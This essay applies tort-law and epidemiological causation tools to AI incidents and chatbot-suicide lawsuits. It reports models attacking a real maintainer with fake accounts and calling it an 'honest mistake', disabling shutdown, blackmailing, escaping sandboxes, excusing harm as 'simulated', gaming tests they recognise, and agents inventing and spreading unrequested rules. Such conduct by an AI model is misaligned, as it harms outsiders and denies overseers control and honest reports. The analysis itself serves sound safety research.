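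Differential diagnosis depends on proof of general causation, because a doctor can't rule in a drug until someone has shown that it can cause the disease. In *Ruggiero v. Warner-Lambert* (2005), which Wong and colleagues cite, a court excluded a differential diagnosis that an expert had offered as evidence of general causation.

The main weakness of ruling out other causes is that some causes are unknown. Suppose a chemical causes 10% of the cases of a disease among patients exposed to it, other known causes account for 15%, and the remaining 75% have no known cause. If a doctor correctly rules out all the other known causes for one patient, the probability that the chemical caused that patient's disease rises only to about 12% (10 / 85).

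This problem decided a long dispute over benzene. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, blamed products containing benzene for his leukaemia, a form so rare that good population studies were scarce. His toxicologist instead weighed several kinds of evidence, using Hill's viewpoints as a guide, and concluded that benzene can cause the disease. The trial judge excluded this testimony. In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision, so Milward could try to prove general causation without a study showing a doubled risk.

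He then lost on specific causation. His medical expert had ruled out smoking and obesity, but 70% to 80% of cases of this leukaemia have no known cause. The First Circuit found in 2016 that she had no reliable way to rule out an unknown cause. Five years later, in *Hardeman v. Monsanto*, the Ninth Circuit allowed similar testimony from experts who blamed a weedkiller for a man's lymphoma. About 70% of lymphoma cases also lack a known cause, but the court accepted that experts could rule out an unknown cause using clinical experience, published research and the patient's records. The two decisions are hard to reconcile on these percentages alone, and the First Circuit's seems to fit them better.

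Skipping an available test can also weaken a claimant's case. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026) mentions a 2025 Illinois trial over the heartburn drug Zantac and colorectal cancer. The claimant had not been tested for a genetic mutation that was an obvious alternative explanation for the cancer. The jury found for the manufacturer, though it may have had reasons other than the missing test.

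For a few diseases, proof that a substance can cause the disease nearly proves that it caused an exposed patient's case. One early study of workers exposed to vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, found a risk ratio of 97 for a rare cancer of the liver's blood vessels, which gives an FAR of 99%. Asbestosis is, by definition, lung scarring caused by asbestos. But as Tortini points out, it often looks the same as scarring with other causes, so the dispute is then over whether the patient has asbestosis.

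### From laboratory demonstrations to an AI incident

Researchers have shown in simulations that language models can deceive, blackmail and sabotage. These experiments are evidence of general causation, since they show that a model can have dispositions that lead it to act this way, but they do not show why a particular deployed system deleted a customer's files. An expert who relied only on the experiments to explain the deletion would be in the same position as the Bendectin experts who could say only that the drug was "capable of causing" harm.

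Even proof that something can cause harm in one model may not apply to another. The insecticide carbaryl causes birth defects in dogs, but Eaton and colleagues explain that dogs lack an enzyme that humans and the other species tested have, so toxicologists assume that humans are not at risk. They can judge this because they know the mechanism. Researchers who train a small model to deceive usually can't say which feature of that training a commercial model would have to share for the result to apply.

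Something like the doubling rule can be applied when the same model has been tested. In a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 and two newer models took severely harmful actions at rates that give an FAR of 0.63, which would pass the Ninth Circuit's test. But a court would probably ask whether the exercise was similar enough to the PyPI incident, just as it asks whether a claimant resembles the people in a study.

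An unfamiliar incident can have the opposite gap. When Claude's helper agents removed skin-tone preferences from Keeper's matching software, the logs recorded what happened in fair detail, but there was no established research on agents that invent a rule and pass it on to one another. An investigator might rule out a bad instruction, a software bug and missing information, and then name misalignment as the cause because nothing else is left. The court in *Ruggiero* rejected this kind of reasoning. The reasoning also leaves out unknown causes, which must be common in systems that researchers understand so poorly.

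Unlike Milward's doctor, investigators of an AI incident can rerun the model. If it keeps inventing such rules in other tasks, that begins to supply the missing evidence of general causation. Rerunning the original session with one thing changed gives evidence about whether that thing contributed to what happened in that session.

Definitions can also make a cause seem proven when it isn't, as with asbestosis, which is by definition caused by asbestos. If "sabotage" means deliberate damage, then sabotage always has a bad motive. But someone still has to show that the damage was sabotage, because a confused model may have left the same broken code.

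The two-cause problem from Anthropic's letter to Congress also has a close medical parallel. Hepatitis B multiplies the risk of liver cancer by about ten, and aflatoxin, a poison found in mouldy food, multiplies it by about three. According to Eaton and colleagues, people exposed to both have about 60 times the usual risk. For a patient with both exposures, the FAR is 0.95 for hepatitis B (1 − 3/60) and 0.83 for aflatoxin (1 − 10/60). These add up to more than 1 because most such cancers need both causes. Under the Restatement, anything without which the harm would not have occurred is a factual cause, so both exposures would count. A misconfigured test environment and a reckless model could both count for the same reason.

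Regulators and developers don't need this level of proof to act. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's observation that an agency may restrict a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", whereas a court needs a probability of more than 50%. Similarly, a laboratory demonstration of sabotage may justify new safeguards even though it doesn't prove that sabotage occurred in a past incident.

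### The chatbot lawsuits

The best-known lawsuits over harm from AI models involve the deaths of teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Character Technologies' app lets users talk to fictional characters. Garcia alleged that the app was designed to make users emotionally dependent and lacked basic protections for children.

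In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the decision did not test whether the app caused the death. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and no jury considered the question.

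Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. The case was still pending in early 2026, with no ruling on causation.

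OpenAI's reply is mostly about specific causation. The company points to another possible cause that began before the exposure, as a drug company might point to a claimant's earlier illness. This is relevant but not decisive, because a chatbot may do the most harm to people who are already at risk. California juries generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. The conduct must have contributed more than trivially, but it does not have to be the only cause.

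Neither side has a risk ratio. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people. The estimate does not show how many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and people in distress may be especially likely to turn to a chatbot. The claimants have to rely instead on the chat logs, which are much more detailed than most medical records.

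Resampling could help with part of the causal chain. Experts could rerun a conversation with a safer model, or with a rule that ends it after repeated signs of danger, to show how the chatbot's replies would have differed. But a rerun can't show what the teenager would have done next. To judge that, a jury would need evidence from psychiatrists and people who knew him.

Another, older legal obstacle is that courts have often treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the death. They make exceptions, for example when the suicide was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to prevent it. A claimant could therefore prove that a chatbot contributed to a suicide and still lose.

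### Why a court may never reach misalignment

These suits rely largely on product liability, which usually requires a claimant to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. A common test for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In the Raine case, the alternative could be a chatbot that stops a conversation or alerts a parent. A jury can compare that design with the actual one without deciding what disposition, if any, led the model to write what it did.

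The same would be true if a company harmed by Mythos 5's package sued Anthropic. The company's lawyers could argue that Anthropic was negligent because it ran a hacking test on a machine with internet access. Anthropic has already said it believes proper isolation would have prevented the incident, which is most of what the lawyers would need to prove causation. They would have little reason to spend money also proving that the model was reckless, unless they wanted punitive damages and could show that Anthropic knew beforehand that the model tended to act this way.

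## What should an AI system's behaviour be compared with?

Someone who says that an incident happened "because of misalignment" means that it would have been less likely with a different model. The claim has no fixed meaning until they specify that model. They don't have to do so, whereas a claimant who sues over a badly designed product usually has to name a better design. There are at least five candidates for the counterfactual baseline, and they lead to different verdicts.

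| Baseline | What the comparison isolates | Whom it tends to exonerate |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with clearer instructions | The effect of the wording | The model, if it stops |
| The same model in a correctly built environment | The effect of the test setup | The model, because a sealed machine protects outsiders from any model |
| Another model in the same situation | Whatever differs between the two models | The test setup, and any fault the models share |
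| An earlier training stage of the same model | What later training changed | The earlier training |
| A conscientious human | The gap between the model and the standard people expect of each other | The testers, because a careful person needs fewer instructions |

### Ten runs out of 122

The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a good test of these baselines because AISI ran the same exercise many times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten runs, a model went beyond what the test allowed by acting against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, a count that Anthropic confirmed in October. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

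In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake" and tried again. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

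With the other six models as the baseline, the calculation is the same as for a heatwave:

RR = (9 / 43) / (1 / 79) ≈ 16.5

FAR = 1 − 1 / 16.5 ≈ 0.94

About 94% of the risk in Mythos 5's runs came from whatever distinguishes it from the others. That figure is fragile because the baseline rests on a single run. One more incident among the other 79 would have halved the ratio, whose 95% range is about 2 to 126. Even that range is probably too narrow, since it was calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used, so some of the nine incidents may have happened partly because of an earlier one.

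The FAR also can't show whether Mythos 5 was more reckless than the other models or just better at finding and carrying out an attack that weaker models would have tried if they could.

### Which other model?

AISI's technical report on the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts to solve a hacking task. The researchers counted how often each model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

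| Baseline model | Its own rate | Risk ratio for Mythos 5 | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 7.5 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 8.6 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 60 | 0.98 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 200 | 0.995 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | Infinite | 1 |

A court that applied the doubling-of-risk rule would blame Mythos 5's peculiarities if it compared the model with Opus 4.8, but not if it compared it with Astra, even though Mythos 5's behaviour is the same in both cases. If every model on the market were equally reckless, a court using this kind of comparison would clear them all.

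Some of the low rates are also less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, their chains of thought mostly cited practical obstacles. A rate of zero is a poor standard of good behaviour if the model would have attacked had it found a way. Across the three OpenAI models, the rate rose with capability, from 0% to 7% to 32%. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated.

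Replays control the situation more tightly, because every model starts from the same point. Anthropic took a point in the transcript of the worst run and let several models continue from there. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0–13%. That gives a risk ratio of at least 6.4 and a FAR of at least 0.84. But the other models had to continue from a history that Mythos 5 had written. Their low rates suggest that they would usually not have taken the next step, but don't show how often they would have reached that point on their own. The choice of starting point also matters. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

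### Why do the newer models do better?

AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models behave much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI's researchers think the newer models may only have been better at recognising an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in such a test in its chain of thought in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore write that they "cannot confidently attribute" the lower rates to better alignment.

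AISI's caution seems right, because the two changes arrived together in the same models, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation. A model that suspects a test might have behaved well anyway, and when Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, their stated reason was mainly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. The reasons stated in a chain of thought may not be the real ones, but these are at least the right reasons for holding back.

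The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 2.7 times as often as Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, the ratio for the same two models was about 200. These ratios don't conflict, because the exercises measured different things, but a comparison that uses "the newer model" as its baseline also needs to specify the test.

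### Clearer instructions

Changing the wording of the prompt is the easiest comparison to run. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises two studies that did this, one on shutdown and one on blackmail. In the shutdown study, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, models stopped disabling the shutdown mechanism once the prompt gave shutdown priority over the maths. With that clear prompt as the baseline, the unclear wording has a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of 1.

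Hopman and colleagues cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% of runs to 18% by removing one instruction from the prompt, which gives the instruction a risk ratio of 4.8 and a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of 0.79. But most people would expect a decent employee to blackmail nobody under either prompt, and compared with that baseline, the model's disposition has a FAR of 1 in the same runs. Both calculations are correct, so someone could cite the first to blame the prompt or the second to blame the model.

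The two studies don't excuse the models equally, however. A model's better behaviour under clearer wording is a good defence only if a reasonable reader could have taken the original wording as permission. In the shutdown experiment, the prompt contained two conflicting tasks, and a careful reader could have put the maths first. The instruction that Hopman's group removed asked the model to think about its prospects, which is very different from permitting blackmail.

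AISI's replays of its incident show that facts and orders can have very different effects. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the software has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code. They inserted as many as 16 statements that implied or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. With all 16 statements included, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

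The missing information has a FAR of 0 when the baseline is the runs with the added facts, and the missing order has a FAR of 0.88 when the baseline is the runs with the prohibition. A defender of the model could fairly say that it stopped in most runs once it had an order. A critic could answer that nobody should need an order after reading 16 such statements, and that the model also ignored the order in three runs. AISI adds that such limits normally come from the developer or user, and that the model may have given less weight to one that appeared in its own notes.

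The result also differs from the PyPI replays, in which one line of tool output showing that the host was live on the public internet ended uploads by the original route. AISI's facts may have had less effect because they were in a summary of a plan already under way, rather than in new tool output. Nobody seems to have tested this by putting the same sentence in both places.

### A correctly built environment

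Proper isolation would have prevented AISI's incident, but it would also have stopped a model with the goal of hurting people. Comparing an incident with what would have happened in a sealed environment always gives a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of 1, whatever the model is like. The comparison can show that the testers made an error, but it can't rule out a fault in the model.

A more informative comparison would correct the task's instructions and leave internet access open. In some of AISI's runs, the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the task looked impossible without breaking the rules. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with this fault. (These ten are a separate count from the ten runs that affected outsiders.) AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards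 more transgressive solutions, but it found that the model also acted against outsiders in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so correcting the instructions would not have prevented every case. Dividing the rate of such actions in Mythos 5's correctly instructed runs by the rate in its faulty runs would show how much the fault contributed.

### A careful person and an earlier version

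AISI hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, explaining that for models with alignment training "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". In effect, the testers had relied on the models to meet the standard of a conscientious person. A conscientious security professional hired to test one network would not trick a stranger into running malicious code just because the contract didn't mention strangers.

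Comparing an AI system with human professionals in the same situation comes closest to what most people mean by misalignment, but nobody has measured this baseline. A tired human tester who has spent days among fictional companies and staff might also mistake a real person for a character in the exercise. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to put human professionals through the same exercise, in a simulation, with the same misleading details.

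Järviniemi and colleagues applied the standard indirectly by judging the model's arguments. They asked models whether the maintainer was real, and compiled 15 kinds of argument that no careful reasoner should accept. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, as though a real maintainer would not use one. In 12% it cited the date being 2026, although that was the actual date. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation. Readers can check each argument, which is an advantage over reporting only a rate, although AISI's researchers chose which arguments to list.

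AISI also compared the model's actions with its own judgement. When the summary included about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it carried on when it resumed the task. Five of the other six models in this comparison showed a similar gap. The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

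This comes closer than most evidence to misalignment in the narrow sense, since it shows that the model could recognise the harm. It is less clear whether it did so during the attack. In one set of runs, AISI asked the model about the maintainer after every turn, and as the task went on, the model more often said the maintainer was simulated. This fits a model that could have recognised the harm but persuaded itself otherwise.

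Comparing the model with a version from an earlier training stage would help to explain where such a habit came from. AISI suspects that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, because those models complete more tasks. The direct test is to replay the incident with saved versions of Mythos 5 from before and after that part of its training. Anthropic would have to do this, because AISI doesn't have the necessary information about the training. An earlier version might attack less often only because it was less able to, so the result would need careful interpretation. If the two versions behaved alike, that part of the training would probably not be to blame, though this wouldn't make the model any better aligned.

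### Twelve factors at once

Each of these comparisons changes something against a particular background, and the result may hold only for that background. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes Propensity Inference, a method that varies the background as well. AISI built 11 test environments in which researchers could switch 12 factors on or off independently. The researchers ran over 600,000 evaluations on 23 models with random combinations of factors, then used Bayesian statistics to estimate how much each factor changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour.

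Six factors were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model with goals of its own. They included a threat to its continued operation, a conflict between its goals and its operators', and whether anyone was monitoring it. The other six, which included the date in the scenario and an explicit instruction to avoid misaligned behaviour, should not change what the model stood to gain.

Strategic factors explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour overall, and about 30% to 70% in individual models. The most influential were goal conflict and an explicit goal in the instructions, each of which multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5. The strongest non-strategic factors were an instruction not to do things humans would disapprove of, and encouragement either to act independently or to consult a human. More capable models were not more strategic overall, although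 there was some evidence that goal conflict affected them more.

AISI concludes that earlier alarming demonstrations partly reflect genuine misalignment, but the evidence for this is moderate. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%, which is a FAR of only 0.3. AISI acknowledges that the even split between the two groups of factors depends on which 12 factors the researchers chose. A model that misbehaves more after its instructions give it a goal may be obeying too readily, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. AISI also acknowledges that a goal conflict may just draw the model's attention to an opportunity to misbehave.

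The method's main strength is that no one can pick the one background that gives the answer they prefer. But its estimates are averages, which can hide cases where two factors have little effect separately but a large effect together.

### Two necessary causes

The 2026 incidents probably had two such factors, a bad setup and a reckless model. Suppose that researchers could run an exercise with every combination of the two, and found these invented rates of harm:

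| | Faulty setup | Sound setup |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless model | 20% | 2% |
| Careful model | 1% | 0% |

For runs with both faults, replacing the model would cut the rate from 20% to 1%, so the model's recklessness has a FAR of 0.95. Repairing the setup would cut it from 20% to 2%, so the faulty setup has a FAR of 0.90. The two add up to 1.85, which is more than 1 because each FAR measures the share of the risk that would disappear if one cause were removed, and much of the same risk would disappear either way. Of the 20 percentage points, the reckless model produces 2 alone and the faulty setup produces 1 alone. The other 17 need both faults, so each FAR includes them.

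In general, if p is the rate with both causes present, p(M) the rate with only the model's fault and p(S) the rate with only the setup's fault, then:

FAR(model) + FAR(setup) = 1 + [p − p(M) − p(S)] / p

The two FARs add up to more than 1 whenever the two faults together do more than their separate effects combined, as with hepatitis B and aflatoxin. In AISI's incident, closing the internet connection would have prevented every action against outsiders, so the open connection has a FAR of 1. Adding the FAR of 0.94 for Mythos 5 compared with the other models gives 1.94.

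A high FAR for the setup is therefore not evidence of a low FAR for the model. Anthropic overlooked this in its letter to Congress. In its October post, however, AISI (2026) described alignment failures as another aspect of the incident and insisted that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves well.

Sometimes people need shares that add up to 100%, for example to divide a bill for damages. One way is to split the jointly caused part evenly. In the invented example, the model would get 2 points plus half of 17, which is 10.5 of the 20, and the setup would get the other 9.5. The even split is only a convention, and it would mislead a developer who was deciding what to repair. The model's share would be 52.5%, but fixing the model alone would prevent 95% of the harm.

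## Where do the comparisons with drugs and weather fail?

A doctor can check whether a patient took a drug without looking at the illness, and a climate scientist can measure carbon dioxide without waiting for a heatwave. Nobody can measure misalignment separately from what a model does, so investigators infer it from the model's behavior and then use it to explain that behavior. This is a problem for every method borrowed from the other two fields, because causality scales, likelihood ratios and FARs all assume that the suspected cause is distinct from its effect.

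### Is the explanation circular?

In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which only restates the question. "Mythos 5 uploaded the package because it is reckless" explains no more than that if the upload is the only evidence of recklessness.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour in many contexts. This resembles what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A motivation is then a pattern in behaviour. It can explain an incident without circularity if the evidence for the pattern comes from other settings, where the pattern could have failed to appear.

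Results from Anthropic allow a rough test of whether recklessness is such a factor. The company gave eight models simulated hacking exercises with no permitted solution. It also gave them ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the sealed environment they worked in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercises | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
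|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5 has a high rate in both columns, so calling it reckless predicts something beyond one upload. But the other models rank very differently in the two columns. The rank correlation between the columns, which would be 1 if the orders matched and −1 if they were reversed, is exactly 0. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion (the 95% range is about −0.7 to 0.7), and Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models. Still, if recklessness were one simple factor, the two orders should be similar, so the word may cover several tendencies that happen to coincide in Mythos 5.

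Investigators can better answer the circularity objection if they treat training as the exposure. A developer can record and change what it trains a model on before anyone sees the behaviour. Anthropic made a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face into a test, and none of its production models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained towards *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) attacked in 38% of runs. The claim that this training made the attack more likely is no more circular than a claim about a drug's effects.

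Mythos 5 offers a similar but less tidy comparison. Anthropic trained two versions, one with a few early exercises in respecting boundaries and one without them. It also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second much more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The evidence supports no more than "probably", because the two versions differed in more than one way and scored about the same on the alignment tests of the time.

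### Models that recognise a test

Being observed doesn't change how a drug molecule acts, but it may change how patients act, so drug trials use placebos and conceal who is getting the real drug. A test is harder to conceal from a language model because the model has to read the test to take it.

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* measured how well three Claude models from 2025 could tell tests from real use. AISI built an environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. The models mentioned that they might be in a test much less often there than in Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool. AISI then used the environment to rerun tasks that its staff had given to Claude. When asked, the models could not reliably tell the results from the original sessions. When AISI used alignment tests instead, the models could still tell them from ordinary use.

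The surroundings had become convincing, but the models could still tell from the tasks that they were being tested. They made these judgements only when asked, so the results don't show that they would have noticed unprompted or acted differently if they had. None of them sabotaged any research in AISI's scenarios, but AISI points out that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when it was confident of success. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations.

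A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse, although the usual fear is that it will behave better. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Lindner and colleagues found Gemini models that worked out which misaligned action a test was meant to detect and then deliberately took it. Another team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated tests as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences.

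The hacking exercises in the table, which recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident, may have had the same problem. Anthropic read the harmful runs and found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors.

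No model did severe harm while saying that everything around it was real, which would be reassuring if models did harm because they thought nothing was real. But a model may instead say that nothing is real because it is about to do harm. This second explanation is plausible for Mythos 5, since realism cues in the earlier replays changed what it wrote but not what it did. Anthropic did not run the same follow-up analyses on these exercises.

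In the incident, Mythos 5 called a real system simulated. In a replica, however realistic, the same statement is true, so the replica also can't show how often a model makes that error. A model that attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation may behave the same there as one that attacks whenever it can persuade itself that it is in a simulation.

Training may have encouraged models to assume they are in a simulation. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes this during training will usually be right. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this assumption to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive acts. In one example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

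Investigators can best address this problem by relying less on invented scenarios. AISI's results suggest that models find it harder to recognise a real task as a test. A replay of an incident starts from a real record, though another model may have to simulate what follows. Searching ordinary logs avoids the problem almost entirely, but investigators then have to wait for the behaviour to occur.

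### One model in many copies

Two patients who react badly to a drug have different bodies and histories, so the second case adds evidence to the first. The four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company add much less to each other, because they all involved the same model, the same exercise and the same misleading name. The runs may not have been separate either. In the one that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found accounts in the company's system that other AI instances had probably left there.

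Statisticians who survey people in groups, such as pupils in the same school, adjust for this kind of similarity. For n observations from one group, the effective number is:

n(effective) = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different groups) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.8, four runs give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. If someone reruns a single model 1,000 times to learn about AI models in general, then even with a ρ of only 0.1, those runs give about as much information as ten runs that each used a different model. These values of ρ are invented, since nobody seems to have estimated it for AI incidents.

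The adjustment depends on the question. For a claim about Mythos 5 alone, the relevant group is its own possible runs, so 1,000 independent reruns from the start of an exercise would count in full. Copies even have an advantage over patients here, because a fault in one copy of a model is present in all of them, although not every run will reveal it. A doctor who confirms one patient's reaction still doesn't know whether the next patient will have it.

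Findings about a model also go out of date quickly. Chemists can make the same molecule for a century while evidence about it accumulates. When Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 in September 2026, it was already testing Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The early version of Opus 4.6 received only a limited assessment, partly because it was an old model with very different training.

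Investigators also cannot assume that a successor has the same fault or a weaker one. On Anthropic's ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anthropic says its training has progressively reduced this behaviour, which is fair for the series as a whole, but the score worsened from Preview to Mythos 5. The newer Opus 5 also lapsed when it took over the internal research model's transcript just before the attack on neighbouring systems, and it almost never held back from attacking.

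Developers can partly make up for the turnover of models by giving every new model the same tests, much as a weather station keeps the same kind of thermometer while the climate changes. Anthropic has made its hacking, sandbox and Hugging Face scenarios a standard part of testing before release. After several generations of models, the results would show trends, as long as later models don't learn to recognise the tests.

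### No physics of motives

Climate scientists know before they study a flood that warmer air holds more moisture, and pharmacologists can often predict how long a drug will stay in the body and which organs it might damage. AI investigators have no comparable theory of what makes a model pursue one thing rather than another, or of how a tendency seen in one task will carry over to others.

Anthropic tried to trace biased reasoning in its models to its source but could not identify a root cause. If training had rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on, but Anthropic found mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0% of its late ones. In Mythos 5.1 the rate stayed at about 2.5%, yet the finished model was much less biased. Anthropic suspects that its newer models benefited from better training environments.

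The measured strength of a tendency does not predict harm very well either. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning but took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often in the hacking exercises. Perhaps biased reasoning leads to serious harm only in a model that is also capable and persistent. That hypothesis is sensible, but investigators with a theory would have known this before the exercises.

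Even the basic terms are unsettled. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises similar questions about models that may seek power in future. Such a model might want power for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, or have only a mix of habits with no single aim. Models of each kind could behave the same way in one incident and very differently later.

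Doctors have often known that a drug works without knowing how. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody explained how it relieves pain until John Vane did in 1971. Doctors knew it worked because patients who took it felt better than patients who did not. Rerunning a model can support causal claims about it in the same way.

Doctors could apply findings from one patient to another because human bodies are broadly alike. Investigators have much less reason to apply a finding from Mythos 5 to another model, or from a hacking exercise to office work. Without a theory of why a finding would hold elsewhere, they should limit a verdict to the model and conditions they tested.

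### Who holds the evidence

Anyone can download temperature records and check a claim about a heatwave, but the records of an AI incident usually belong to the developer, which also has the model and knows how it was trained. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their October 2026 review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. However, the review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so the reviewers could criticise the company's argument but not check the data behind it.

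A developer's veto over publishing reviews matters even when it isn't used. A favourable review still has value if the reviewers didn't soften their views to get it published, but outsiders can't tell a blocked review from one that nobody wrote. Drug companies could once leave disappointing trials unpublished in much the same way, but US law now requires them to register most later-stage trials within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Developers could likewise announce each review when it begins.

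The terms of access vary even for the same reviewer. The companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers could not judge that material themselves.

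Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended those redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

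That argument is weaker for incidents, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. But explaining why the model behaved as it did requires details of its training, which a developer has the most reason to keep secret. The strongest answer to the circularity objection depends on those details, and they are the evidence outsiders are least likely to get.

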